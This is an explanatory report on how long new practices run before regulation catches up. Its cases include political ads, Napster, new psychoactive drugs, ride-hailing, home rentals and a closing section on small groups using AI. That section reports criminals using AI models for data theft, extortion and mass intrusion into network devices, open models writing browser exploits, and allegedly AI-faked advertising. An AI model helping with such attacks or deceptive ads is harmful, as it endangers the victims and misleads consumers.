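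Turnout records show whether people voted but not for whom, so the experiment would have missed anyone the ads persuaded to switch sides. Allcott and colleagues also tried to measure this kind of persuasion. Working with Meta, they recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users and replaced all political ads in the feeds of a random subset with other ads for the last six weeks before the same election. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

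Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week. Removing political ads for other users had no detectable effect on what they knew about the election, how polarised they were, what they thought of Trump, whether they voted, whom they voted for or how much they donated. The results were much the same for a further group of Facebook users, who lost only the ads targeted with advertisers' own data, such as lists of supporters.

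Political ads can be worth buying even when an experiment detects no effect. Allcott and colleagues' central estimate is that $1,000 of presidential advertising on Facebook gained 14 net votes, where a net vote is a one-vote change in the margin between the candidates. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of one vote to a gain of 30. An earlier study of television ads found about six votes per $1,000. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that Facebook ads are useless, or that they are several times as cost-effective as television ads.

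No comparable experiment exists for the Russian campaign of 2016, but Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) approximated one in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during 2016 and collected the posts in the users' feeds. They later identified which posts came from Russian accounts and checked whether the people exposed to them had changed their views or votes.

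A 2023 study of US Twitter users found no meaningful relationship between exposure to posts from Russian influence accounts during the 2016 election campaign and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting behaviour. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures, and strong Republicans, who were likely to vote for Trump anyway, saw about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed had about four Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

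Eady and colleagues point out that their data can't prove cause and effect, and the sample is small. The 90 per cent interval for the change in Trump's vote runs from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. The upper end is about the same as Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, but only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so any effect on the whole electorate would have been much smaller. The study covers only Twitter posts, not the Facebook ads or the hacked emails.

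### Why wide access and small effects are compatible

Low prices let more people advertise, but the effect of an additional ad depends on how it changes someone who sees it. When ads become cheap, more people buy them, including the opponents of whoever started, so each ad competes with more political messages. Even Acronym, which ran one of the larger independent campaigns of 2020, accounted for only 0.68 per cent of the money spent on federal races on Facebook between February and election day, according to the *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*.

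Allcott and colleagues found that 46 per cent of the presidential ads seen by the Facebook users they studied asked for donations, 17 per cent collected contact details, and only 26 per cent tried to persuade. Campaigns mostly showed these ads to their own supporters. For the 2018 Senate races, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Campaigns’ Facebook Ad Use Depends on Timing, Goals* reports that 35 per cent of the ads aimed mainly to persuade and only 2 per cent encouraged people to vote or come to an event. A candidate can therefore raise money and build a mailing list through Facebook even if the ads have no immediate effect on votes.

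The experiments also took place where ads probably matter least. Nearly every American voter had an opinion of Trump by autumn 2020. Access widened most in races for lower offices, where many voters have never heard of the candidates. Allcott and colleagues compare their result with five earlier experiments, some of them in such races:

| Election | Net votes gained per 1,000 ad views | Standard error |
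|---|---|---|
| US president, 2020 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| US state legislature, 2012 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Texas lieutenant governor, Republican primary, 2014 | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| Berlin state parliament, 2016 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| US House, Florida, 2018 | −0.38 | 7.96 |
| Mexican municipalities, 2018 | 23.09 | 14.21 |

None of these estimates is twice its standard error, which is roughly the usual threshold for ruling out chance. Most of the estimates for less prominent races are higher than the presidential one, as one would expect if ads work better for unknown candidates, but the uncertainty is so large that the true effects might all be zero. The Mexican ads, which told voters how well their local government had performed, may be an exception.

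### Can small effects decide close races?

Campaigners often reply that a few hundred votes can decide an election, so even a tiny effect can determine who governs.

Suppose a challenger for a state legislature would lose by 100 votes out of 20,000 without advertising. She spends $5,000 on Facebook ads, which buys about 200,000 ad views at the average price in the 2020 experiment, or ten for each voter. If each $1,000 gains her 14 net votes, she gains 70 and still loses by 30. If it gains her 30, the top of the range, she gains 150 and wins by 50. A small group could therefore plausibly change the result of a very close election with $5,000 of advertising.

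However, she doesn't know in advance that the race will be so close. Suppose that without ads, any result from a 2,000-vote loss to a 2,000-vote win is equally likely. An extra 70 votes would then change the outcome only if she would otherwise have lost by less than 70, which happens about 1.75 per cent of the time. If 1,000 challengers each spent $5,000 in races like this, and their opponents spent nothing, the ads would change the winner in 17 or 18 of them. A party contesting hundreds of seats might pay for that, since it could gain control of a chamber. The ads are a poor bet for a single challenger, and she can expect no advantage if her opponent also spends $5,000.

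By the same arithmetic, if Acronym's effects on turnout held for everyone it targeted, it gained roughly 6,000 net votes across five states, at about $1,500 each. This estimate leaves out any voters who switched sides, so the true number could be higher. The smallest margin in any of those states was about 10,500 votes, in Arizona.

The Russian ads cost about $100,000. At 30 net votes per $1,000, they would have moved 3,000 votes. Using a narrower definition of presidential ads, Allcott and colleagues estimate a range that reaches 77 net votes per $1,000, or 7,700 votes. Trump won Michigan by about 10,700 votes, his smallest margin in the states that decided the 2016 election, and Hillary Clinton would also have had to win Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Rates from 2020 may not fit these ads, which had a different purpose, but Aggarwal and colleagues also consider it implausible that the ads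 changed the outcome by affecting turnout. The argument that ads could swing close races is therefore much stronger for local elections than for the 2016 presidential election, which made people worry about Facebook.

### What the archives miss

Ad archives cover only paid content. Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, used Meta's internal data to study 49 networks of accounts that hid who was behind them. The networks reached at least 37 million American Facebook users, but only about 545,000 of them were reached through ads alone. Three of the networks accounted for more than 70 per cent of the people reached, mostly because ordinary users reshared their posts.

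Some of the networks were very small. One group in Kosovo had six fake accounts and a comedy page it had taken over. It posted memes and links to copied Fox News articles, apparently to make money, and unconnected users reshared its posts hundreds of thousands of times. None of those reshares would appear in the ad archives. Reach on this scale doesn't imply much influence, though. Among users who saw anything from the 49 networks shortly before the election, the networks' posts made up an average of 0.3 per cent of the political content they viewed.

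The archives are also incomplete for paid ads. Facebook gives the number of views only as a range and doesn't fully disclose whom the advertiser was trying to reach. When Fowler, Franz and Ridout reviewed the archives in 2019, Google listed ads only for federal and statewide races, which left out the state legislative candidates for whom cheap access mattered most. Some ads disappeared from Facebook's archive after researchers found them there. Campaigns' official spending reports don't fill these gaps, because a campaign can describe a payment to a consultant simply as "advertising".

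The most serious gap is the period before May 2018. By then Facebook had been selling ads to campaigns for more than ten years, with almost no limits, and had published no record of them. The Russian ads are an exception, because members of Congress released them. For other ads from that period, researchers have to rely on donation records, interviews and whatever screenshots people kept. Nobody outside the company can say how many state legislative candidates advertised on Facebook in 2010 or 2014, or whether the first to do so won more often than those who started later.

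## How long windows last across cases

Records show when rules eventually applied to ride-hailing, token sales and political advertising on Facebook, although nobody can name most of the early political advertisers. The table compares these three cases with three others that widen the range: Napster, a music-sharing program; short-term rentals in New York City; and mephedrone, a stimulant that British shops sold openly until 2010.

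| Practice | First public demonstration | Use by small groups | Official recognition | Binding rule | Enforcement | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rides in private cars, California | Mid-2012 | Mid-2012 | Autumn 2012 | September 2013 | September 2013 | 15 months |
| Napster, United States | June 1999 | June 1999 | July 2000 | Existing copyright law | March 2001 | 21 months |
| Mephedrone, Britain | 1929 | 2007 | 2008 | April 2010 | April 2010 | About 3 years |
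| Token sales, United States | July 2013 | July 2013 | July 2017 | Existing securities law | December 2017 | 53 months |
| Facebook political ads with no named sponsor, United States | November 2007 | November 2007 | 2011 | March 2023 | May 2018, by Facebook | 10.5 years |
| Short-term rentals, New York City | 2007 | 2008 | 2010 | May 2011 | September 2023 | About 15 years |

The longest window lasted about twelve times as long as the shortest. Length varied by place as well as by practice. For ride-hailing, the window was as short as 5 months in the Netherlands and as long as 38 months in Austin, depending on the end date.

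Mephedrone shows why it helps to subtract the diffusion delay from the response lag. Chemists first described the drug in 1929, so that lag was 81 years. But for most of that time hardly anyone outside a laboratory had heard of it, so the window lasted only about three years.

### Napster

In June 1999 Shawn Fanning, an 18-year-old student, released Napster, a free program that let people copy songs from each other's computers. Record companies sued that December. Copyright law plainly covered the copying, so the main question was whether Napster was liable for what its users did. In July 2000 a federal judge ordered Napster to stop, but an appeals court suspended the order two days later. In February 2001 the appeals court mostly agreed with the judge, who then ordered Napster to block the songs that the record companies identified. Its filters let too many through, and in July the free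 service went offline permanently.

Napster was easy to stop because it kept a central index of who had which song, so one order to the company could cut off tens of millions of people. Programs such as LimeWire soon offered the same thing without a central index, and a court didn't shut LimeWire down until October 2010. Existing law ended Napster in about two years, but people could still download free music a decade later, so the length of the window depends on whether we measure how long the company lasted or how long the practice did.

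### New drugs

New psychoactive substances imitate banned drugs but aren't yet controlled themselves. When a government bans one, chemists can alter the molecule slightly and sell the result legally. Each compound has its own window, and a seller who has the next compound ready before the current one is banned can stay in business indefinitely.

Several sources give a time to control of about a year, although they start the clock at different points:

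- In Sweden, Helander, Bäckberg and Beck (2020), in *Drug trends and harm related to new psychoactive substances (NPS) in Sweden*, tested samples from 2,626 suspected poisonings and found 159 new or uncommon substances. Three-quarters were legal when first detected. The delay from first detection to a ban had a median of about 1 year and a mean of 1.6, and ranged from 2 months to about 8 years.
- In the United States, officials told Congress's auditors that banning a single new variant of the painkiller fentanyl typically took over a year, even by temporary order, according to GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021).
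- In the European Union, the drugs agency assessed three stimulants in May 2025, and member states had until July 2026 to ban them, according to EUDA's *EU takes action to control three harmful new drugs* (2026). That is 14 months, even though a reform in 2018 had cut the time that countries get for the last step from 12 months to 6, as EMCDDA's *New legislation, bringing faster response to new drugs, applies from today* explains.

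Most of the Swedish drugs disappeared once the government banned them. But two stimulants, MDPV and alpha-PVP, became most popular after their bans, so a ban didn't always close the window.

Some governments have tried to end the cycle by banning whole classes of drugs. In 2016 Britain outlawed the supply of any psychoactive substance it hadn't exempted. In 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned all fentanyl variants with certain chemical structures. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* reports that Congress extended that order ten times. Congress made the ban permanent in 2025. China banned fentanyl variants as a class in 2019 and many synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis, in 2021.

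In the United States, police reports of fentanyl variants that the DEA hadn't banned by name fell by 89 per cent, from 7,058 in 2016–17 to 787 in 2018–19. Most of that drop came from leaving 11 variants out of the second count because the DEA had banned them by name shortly before the class ban. Those 11 produced 5,065 reports in 2018–19. Including them gives a total of 5,852, a fall of only about 17 per cent. The GAO didn't try to establish what caused the decline.

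*Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) provides better evidence from Britain, comparing bans with the drugs that laboratories found in people who had died. British bans usually came first, but the drugs tended to disappear only after China, the main producer, banned them too. For example, laboratories found mephedrone in 46 deaths in 2010, the year Britain banned it, and still found it in 34 in 2015. China banned it in October 2015, and the number fell to 7 in 2016.

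Britain's class ban took effect in May 2016, so the two explanations are hard to separate for mephedrone. Many of these drugs go out of fashion within a few years anyway. The synthetic cannabinoids are stronger evidence, because the whole class declined together. Detections fell from 112 in 2021, the year of China's class ban, to 14 in 2022, but 3 of those 14 were of two new compounds whose structures the Chinese ban did not cover.

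Class bans may also have slowed the invention of new drugs. The number of substances new to Europe fell from about 100 a year in 2014 and 2015 to a 14-year low in 2023, which EUDA thinks may partly reflect controls in Europe and in producer countries. But sellers can move to a different class. Opioids called nitazenes followed the bans on fentanyl variants, and Britain and China banned nitazenes as a class in 2025. Another family, the orphines, was already circulating by then. One of them, cychlorphine, first appeared in 2022, and American laboratories and police had found it about 230 times by 2026, according to Filter (2026), a drug policy magazine.

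Some users went back to older drugs. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, deaths involving cocaine rose from 1,346 in the three years before the 2016 ban to 2,393 in the three years after it, according to *Deaths from novel psychoactive substances in England, Wales and Northern Ireland*. The ban can't explain the whole increase, because these deaths had been rising since 2011.

### Why ride-hailing laws spread faster than rental laws

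American states regulated ride-hailing much faster than short-term rentals, even though Airbnb began in 2007, several years before anyone offered rides in private cars through an app. Erika Rosebrook's doctoral dissertation, *Uber Politics* (Michigan State University, 2019), covers every state law on either business from 2009 to 2018. Rosebrook found that 26 states had a ride-hailing law by the end of 2015, about 18 months after Colorado passed its law. By the end of 2018, 49 states had one, but only 21 to 24, depending on what counts, had a law on short-term rentals. Florida had passed the first short-term rental law in 2011.

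Rosebrook's explanation is that each issue went to the level of government that already handled something similar. Ride-hailing raised questions about insurance, which American states regulate. Drivers' personal policies generally didn't cover paid rides, so insurers wanted clear rules about who paid for an accident. They also saw a new market, and agreed with Uber and Lyft on model wording for state bills. The bills went to insurance committees, which debated coverage, but they usually also exempted the companies from the rules for ordinary carriers and stopped cities from adding their own.

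Short-term rentals looked like a question of land use, which cities usually control. The states mainly wanted their share of hotel taxes, and Airbnb agreed to collect these, often without any new law. The Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank, also offered state legislators a model bill to stop cities from restricting rentals, while the hotel industry offered one that would make owners pay $2,500 to register each unit. Only Arizona and Idaho adopted the Goldwater version. Georgia's legislature studied rentals in 2015 and 2018, and both times left most of the rules to local governments.

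This is plausible, but Rosebrook developed the explanation from the same two businesses it explains. Uber and Lyft also lobbied far more widely than Airbnb. Between 2011 and 2018, Uber or Lyft had a registered lobbyist in the average state 56 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for Airbnb. Rosebrook's statistical models showed no reliable link between whether a state acted and either lobbying or party control, but with only 50 states, they could easily have missed one.

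Union membership stood out. In the main model, a state with about 7 per cent of its workers in unions had a 72 per cent chance of adopting a ride-hailing law by 2015, while a state with 20 per cent in unions had only about a 20 per cent chance. Unions opposed many of these laws, so they may have delayed legalisation.

Rules for home rentals varied much more than rules for ride-hailing because most states left rentals to cities. By July 2017, all 100 of the largest American cities allowed ride-hailing. Only 66 clearly allowed home rentals, while 12 limited and 9 banned them, according to Ballotpedia's *Local government responses to the sharing economy (ridesharing/homesharing)* (2017).

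New York City had a strict rule early but couldn't enforce it. From May 2011, state law banned renting out most whole apartments for less than 30 days. But Airbnb didn't publish hosts' addresses, so inspectors had to track down illegal rentals one at a time. In 2014 the state attorney general's office found that nearly three-quarters of the Airbnb rentals it examined appeared to break the law. The city later passed a law requiring platforms to hand over data about their hosts, but a federal judge blocked it in January 2019.

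In September 2023 the city began enforcing a new system that bars platforms from processing payments for hosts who haven't registered with the city. Airbnb's short-stay listings there fell by more than 80 per cent within about two months, partly because many hosts switched to stays of 30 days or more. The window lasted about three years if we date its close by the earlier rule, and about fifteen if we date it by effective enforcement.

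### Counting windows that are still open

Many states had no rental law when Rosebrook's data ended. These cases are right-censored, and a small invented example shows how much difference it makes to leave them out:

| Practice | Years observed | Status at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Closed |
| B | 2 | Closed |
| C | 3 | Still open |
| D | 4 | Closed |
| E | 5 | Still open |
| F | 6 | Still open |

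The three closed windows lasted 2.3 years on average. The average for all six must be higher, because even if the three open windows closed tomorrow, it would be 3.5 years.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, also uses the cases that are still open. Its most common method, Kaplan-Meier, calculates the share of windows under observation that stay open each time one closes, and multiplies these shares together. After one year, 5 of 6 windows are still open. At year two, 4 of the remaining 5 stay open, so the estimated share still open is 5/6 × 4/5, or 67 per cent. Practice C then drops out, because nobody knows what happened to it after year three. Of the three windows still under observation at year four, two stay open, which lowers the estimate to 5/6 × 4/5 × 2/3, or 44 per cent. Because the estimate first falls below half at year four, the estimated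 median is 4 years, twice the median of the closed cases.

The method assumes that the window for a practice like C, which began only three years ago, will close at the same rate as the windows for older practices did. If regulators are speeding up or slowing down, the estimate will be wrong.

The same approach works for Rosebrook's data. Half of the states had a ride-hailing law by the end of 2015, so the median delay was about three and a half years from the first rides in private cars. Fewer than half had a rental law by the end of 2018, so the median delay there was more than ten years from the opening of Airbnb's website. An average over only the states that acted would understate the delay. However, some of the other states may never pass a law because they are content to leave rentals to cities, and calling them late would be misleading.

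The Swedish median of about a year has the same problem. It can include only drugs that Sweden eventually banned, so the true median is probably longer.

The choice of method can also change a conclusion. When Rosebrook reran the ride-hailing analysis as a survival model, the link with union membership was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

### Which cases people remember

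Relying on famous cases causes the opposite error, making windows seem longer than they were, because people mostly remember the gaps that mattered. Suppose that of 100 new practices, 80 end after six months and 20 last five years, for an average of 1.4 years. If people remember 1 in 20 of the short ones and half of the long ones, they will remember 4 short cases and 10 long ones, which average 3.7 years. The two errors won't necessarily cancel out, because their sizes depend on different things.

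The six cases in the first table are all famous, and Napster is there because it ended quickly, so an average of their windows would mean very little. Five of the six are also American, and all ended within the past 30 years. Biber and colleagues criticise research on platforms for ignoring the many earlier innovations that briefly upset a regulated industry.

Of these cases, new drugs have the most nearly complete record, because the EU's warning system lists every one that member states report, whether or not it becomes popular. The system recorded 884 between 1997 and 2021 (Evans-Brown, Gallegos and colleagues, 2022, *New psychoactive substances*). Officials were worried enough to formally assess only 37 at EU level, and the EU banned 27, although individual countries banned many more. Someone who had heard only of mephedrone and fentanyl would greatly overestimate how often a new drug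 causes a crisis.

### What goes with a short window

The next table lists features that might make a window shorter or longer. The entries are judgements, and some could reasonably go the other way.

| Case, shortest window first | Existing law applied | Harm visible early | Organised losers | Single point of control | Easy to relocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing, California | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
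| Napster | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mephedrone | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Token sales | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Political ads | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
| Rentals, New York | From 2011 | No | Yes | Yes, but unused until 2023 | No |

An existing law helps only if someone is able and willing to use it, as with Ogburn's injured workers. Record companies could afford to sue Napster, but token buyers mostly didn't want to sue while prices were rising. New York had a law aimed directly at short-term rentals for 12 years before it could enforce the law well.

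In the two cases with the shortest windows, the businesses losing out were organised taxi companies and record labels, which complained almost at once. But hotels also fought Airbnb in New York, and that window was the longest of all.

Institutions seem to respond faster once visible harm becomes news. Facebook did very little for a decade, then began requiring disclaimers within about eight months of admitting that it had sold ads to Russian accounts. But deaths alone don't guarantee a quick response. The DEA did not ban the stimulant N-ethylpentylone until August 2018, and DEA (2018) linked the drug to 151 overdose deaths since 2015.

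All six practices had many satisfied users, so popularity can't explain why some windows lasted longer. Users may have more influence on the kind of rule that ends the window. Californians kept their cheap rides under a new licence, whereas Napster lost in court despite its popularity. A large following can also attract regulation. Peterson (2023) argues that American cities' responses to short-term rentals depend on the amount of Airbnb activity per resident. Fast growth might therefore bring a rule sooner but make an outright ban less likely.

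A single point of control seems to affect how completely a window closes more than how soon it closes. New York's payment rule, China's class ban on synthetic cannabinoids and the action against Napster's index each had a large effect within months. But Facebook could have required disclaimers at any time from 2007 and didn't do so until 2018.

A practice can continue after one country has acted against it by moving to another. Token issuers could register in Switzerland, and drug suppliers could buy from outside China. European authorities reported 4.5 tonnes of synthetic cathinones, the family that includes mephedrone, in 2021 and at least 37 tonnes in 2023. The European Union Drugs Agency attributes most of this to a few bulk shipments from India.

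Six cases are far too few to test these ideas. Suppose someone checks six features that have no effect, each present in three of the six cases. Each feature has a 1 in 10 chance of exactly matching either the three shortest windows or the three longest. If the features are independent, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one will match. A perfect match would therefore be weak evidence, and no feature in the table matches perfectly. The single point of control probably has the best support, because in several cases we can see what happened just before and just after someone used it. Organised losers and existing law are plausible, but each has a clear counterexample.

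### What became of the early entrants

The length of the window doesn't predict well what happened to early entrants. Uber and Lyft had the shortest window in the table, yet they became legal and grew very large. Napster's window was six months longer, and it went bankrupt in 2002.

Airbnb also became legal in most places. It went public in December 2020 and ended its first day of trading worth more than $80 billion. Expedia bought HomeAway, a rental site older than Airbnb, in 2015, and General Motors bought what was left of Sidecar. A software company bought Napster's name and technology for about $5 million. Outcomes for token issuers and exchanges ranged from a small fine to prison.

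The British shops that sold mephedrone and its successors mostly had to find another product or close. The 2016 ban made selling such drugs a crime, and *The Dynamic Environment of Crypto Markets* reports that the numbers of British online and high-street sellers fell afterwards. Some of the trade may have moved to street dealers and hidden websites.

The new rules were easiest for political advertisers, who only had to add a line of text and confirm an address. Candidates who had advertised cheaply before 2018 could continue to do so.

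A platform company can fare very differently from the people who earn money through it. Most Airbnb hosts are small. The company told Georgia's legislators in 2018 that 85 per cent of its 12,000 hosts in the state listed only one property. When New York began enforcing its registration rule, Airbnb could make up the lost business in other cities, but a host with one apartment in Brooklyn had to find a long-term tenant or stop renting it out.

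## What small groups have done with AI so far

Anyone with a payment card can use most leading AI models on the day they come out, so the diffusion delay is close to zero for ordinary work such as writing software or advertisements. The delay is longer for uses the developer forbids, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts. People who want AI for those uses have to wait for a good enough open-weight model, as do people who can't send their data to another company.

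### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. On this index, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the leading model from January to late May 2026. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

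Epoch's definition favours open models. It counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the estimates made by resampling the test results. If its central score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. Under the 5 per cent definition, the lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so open models seem to have fallen slightly further behind.

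Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked at individual releases instead. He measured the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched a model's score to the day that model's weights became public. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, released on 1 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November. No open model had overtaken it by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

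So the lag on release day is shorter than the usual wait. If a new open model came out every 60 days, and each was 64 days behind at release, the average lag over the whole period would be 94 days.

Other estimates use different tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can finish. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, uses 17 tests, 8 of which have private questions. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch's estimate for hacking ability, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports another from a British government institute.

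| What the estimate compares | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General index, early 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter definition | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
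| Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |

The difference between results on public and private tests is probably the most useful number here. Developers can tune a model to public test questions, and Epoch thinks the makers of open models plausibly do this more aggressively. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, also suspects Chinese developers of focusing slightly more on such tests, though it calls their models strong. A small group's own problem isn't in any public test, so for an unusual task, eight to ten months may be a better guess than four.

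Even a ten-month lag is shorter than the 15 months California took to write rules for ride-hailing, the fastest response among the six cases compared earlier. If institutions took 15 months to limit a use of AI that needs an open model, small groups would still have about five months to use it first, or eleven if the lag were four months.

### Prices, hardware and skill

The price of a given level of performance has fallen even faster than open models have caught up. In March 2025, Epoch estimated that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens (fragments of text) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

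Open models have also pushed prices down. A newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page said that DeepSeek-R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the price. The price gap between the best open and closed models has since narrowed. In September 2026, the best open model cost 60 per cent as much as the leading closed model, according to Mozilla.

The cost of a finished job has fallen less than these figures suggest, because they are prices for a fixed amount of text and newer models often write far more before they answer. A model that works by itself for hours can use millions of tokens. If a group always uses the best model, its bill may not fall at all.

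Downloading a model is also much easier than running it. The weights of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. Holding them in memory would take 18 of the 80-gigabyte chips that data centres have commonly used for AI. Most small groups would have to rent this hardware from a company that could cut them off. Smaller models, which people can run at home with nobody watching, avoid this problem but reach the same capabilities later. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year or less.

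In July 2026, American and British government testers measured Kimi K3's skill at attacking a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Forkast reports that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

An attack that stops at step 17 may be useless to a beginner, who can't do the rest, but an experienced hacker might be able to continue from there. So an expert could already benefit from today's downloadable model, while a beginner might have to wait for another release or two.

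### Removing an ability: Kimi K3.1 Pro

A general index can also mislead when a developer deliberately weakens one ability. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the model. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company did this because it didn't want freely available weights to extend what the most capable hacking models could do.

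Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts by also training a version without them and giving both versions real software flaws to exploit in a controlled setting. The uncut version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released one solved 81 per cent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

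The ability still spread, probably with little delay. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash had already scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so a determined attacker could download a higher-scoring model. People with enough skill and computing power can also train K3.1 Pro further on the kind of material that Moonshot left out. Removing an ability delays its spread mainly to people who can't do this extra training, and only if other developers are equally careful.

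A model can be dangerous without matching the best ones. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open model that was six to seven months behind the best models at hacking. The developers of the Firefox web browser publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to produce working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The model's lag didn't protect users, because what mattered was whether an attack could be ready before the update reached them.

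### Medvi

The most famous business that a tiny team has built with AI is Medvi, an American telehealth company that sells weight-loss drugs online. Matthew Gallagher started it in September 2024 with $20,000. It has two employees, Gallagher and his younger brother, and reported sales of $401 million in 2025. A *New York Times* profile in April 2026 put its profit at about 16 per cent of sales, or $65 million.

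The sales come to about $200 million for each of the two employees, but this figure is misleading because other companies employ most of the people who do the work.

| Part of the business | Who or what does it | Could a small company buy it before AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Website code, text, advertising images, routine customer service | AI tools, directed by the founder | Yes, from freelancers and agencies, but more slowly and at a higher price |
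| Consultations and prescriptions | Doctors working through outside companies | Yes |
| Making and shipping the drugs | Outside pharmacies | Yes |
| Part of the advertising | Affiliates, who are independent marketers paid for the customers they bring in | Yes |

At Medvi, AI did the work of the first few people a founder would otherwise have hired. This shortened the time needed to set up the company and kept the cost low enough for someone with $20,000. Doctors and pharmacists still had to do the licensed and physical work. Medvi could sell drugs within weeks because contractors already offered these services to any company that wanted to sell them online under its own name.

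AI also had nothing to do with the demand. Millions of Americans wanted the new weight-loss drugs, and many couldn't afford the brands. Medvi sold compounded versions, which pharmacies mix themselves and which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't approve. A drug shortage made this business possible, because American rules let pharmacies make what are essentially copies of a drug while the FDA lists it as being in shortage. The FDA declared the shortage of tirzepatide, the drug in Zepbound, over in December 2024, and that of semaglutide, the drug in Wegovy, in February 2025. Many sellers kept going by describing their products as tailored to individual patients, but drug regulators would decide how long they could continue.

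In September 2025 the FDA began by publishing more than 55 warning letters to online sellers of compounded weight-loss drugs. The law firm Spencer Fane recalls in *FDA and Novo Nordisk Warn of GLP-1 Telehealth Compounding Take Down* (2026) that these felt like "compliance theater" and that most of the industry carried on as before. A second batch of 30 followed, and Moon, Alkire and Close list Medvi among the recipients.

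The FDA's letter to Medvi is dated 20 February 2026, about 17 months after the company started. Mondaq's *GLP-1 Compliance* describes the batch of letters as mainly alleging unlawful marketing. Before sending another letter of the same date, *Viv Health, Inc. dba VIV RX* (2026), FDA officials read that company's website in December 2025. They wrote to it two months later about claims they considered false or misleading.

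A warning letter is a regulator's allegation that no judge has tested. It imposes no fine and doesn't stop the company from trading. By the five dates used for the earlier cases, it counts as official recognition rather than enforcement, so Medvi's 17 months are the time to the first official objection, and the window lasted at least that long. In June 2026 the FDA was still at the same stage with the rest of the industry. It published 25 more letters that month, some about much the same kind of claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026). By then, the window for these sellers had been open for at least 21 months since Medvi entered it.

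Journalists have separately alleged that some advertisements for Medvi showed doctors who didn't exist and before-and-after photographs altered with AI. If they are right, AI helped the business partly by making deceptive advertising cheaper. Nobody has shown how much of the $401 million came from such advertising, or how much of the advertising Medvi's affiliates produced without being asked.

Medvi was also one of many such sellers. The three batches total about 110 letters, though some sellers may have received more than one. Most of these businesses could contract with the same doctors and use the same AI tools, but none of the others became famous for earning hundreds of millions of dollars with two employees. Gallagher may have been unusually good at advertising, lucky, or both.

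We can't judge from a press profile how good a bet this was, because reporters choose a company after it has succeeded, and the profile would read the same however many others had failed. Suppose 1,000 people each put $20,000 into a business like this, and one makes $65 million while the rest lose everything. The average gain is about $45,000. If 4,000 people try and still only one succeeds, the average is a loss of nearly $4,000.

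### Crime and influence operations

AI developers publish reports on people they catch misusing their models. These reports are the best public evidence of what criminals with few resources have done with AI.

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that one person had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and government bodies, within about a month. The person threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Work on this scale would once have taken a team. Anthropic closed the accounts, built a tool to detect similar behaviour and passed technical details to other companies and the authorities. It didn't say whether any victims paid.

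Amazon, which runs a large cloud business and develops its own models, described a similar case in February 2026. One person or a small group, apparently with limited skills, used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in five weeks. The attackers mostly got in through weak passwords. AI let them try far more networks but didn't make them much better at breaking into well-defended ones, which they tended to abandon for easier targets.

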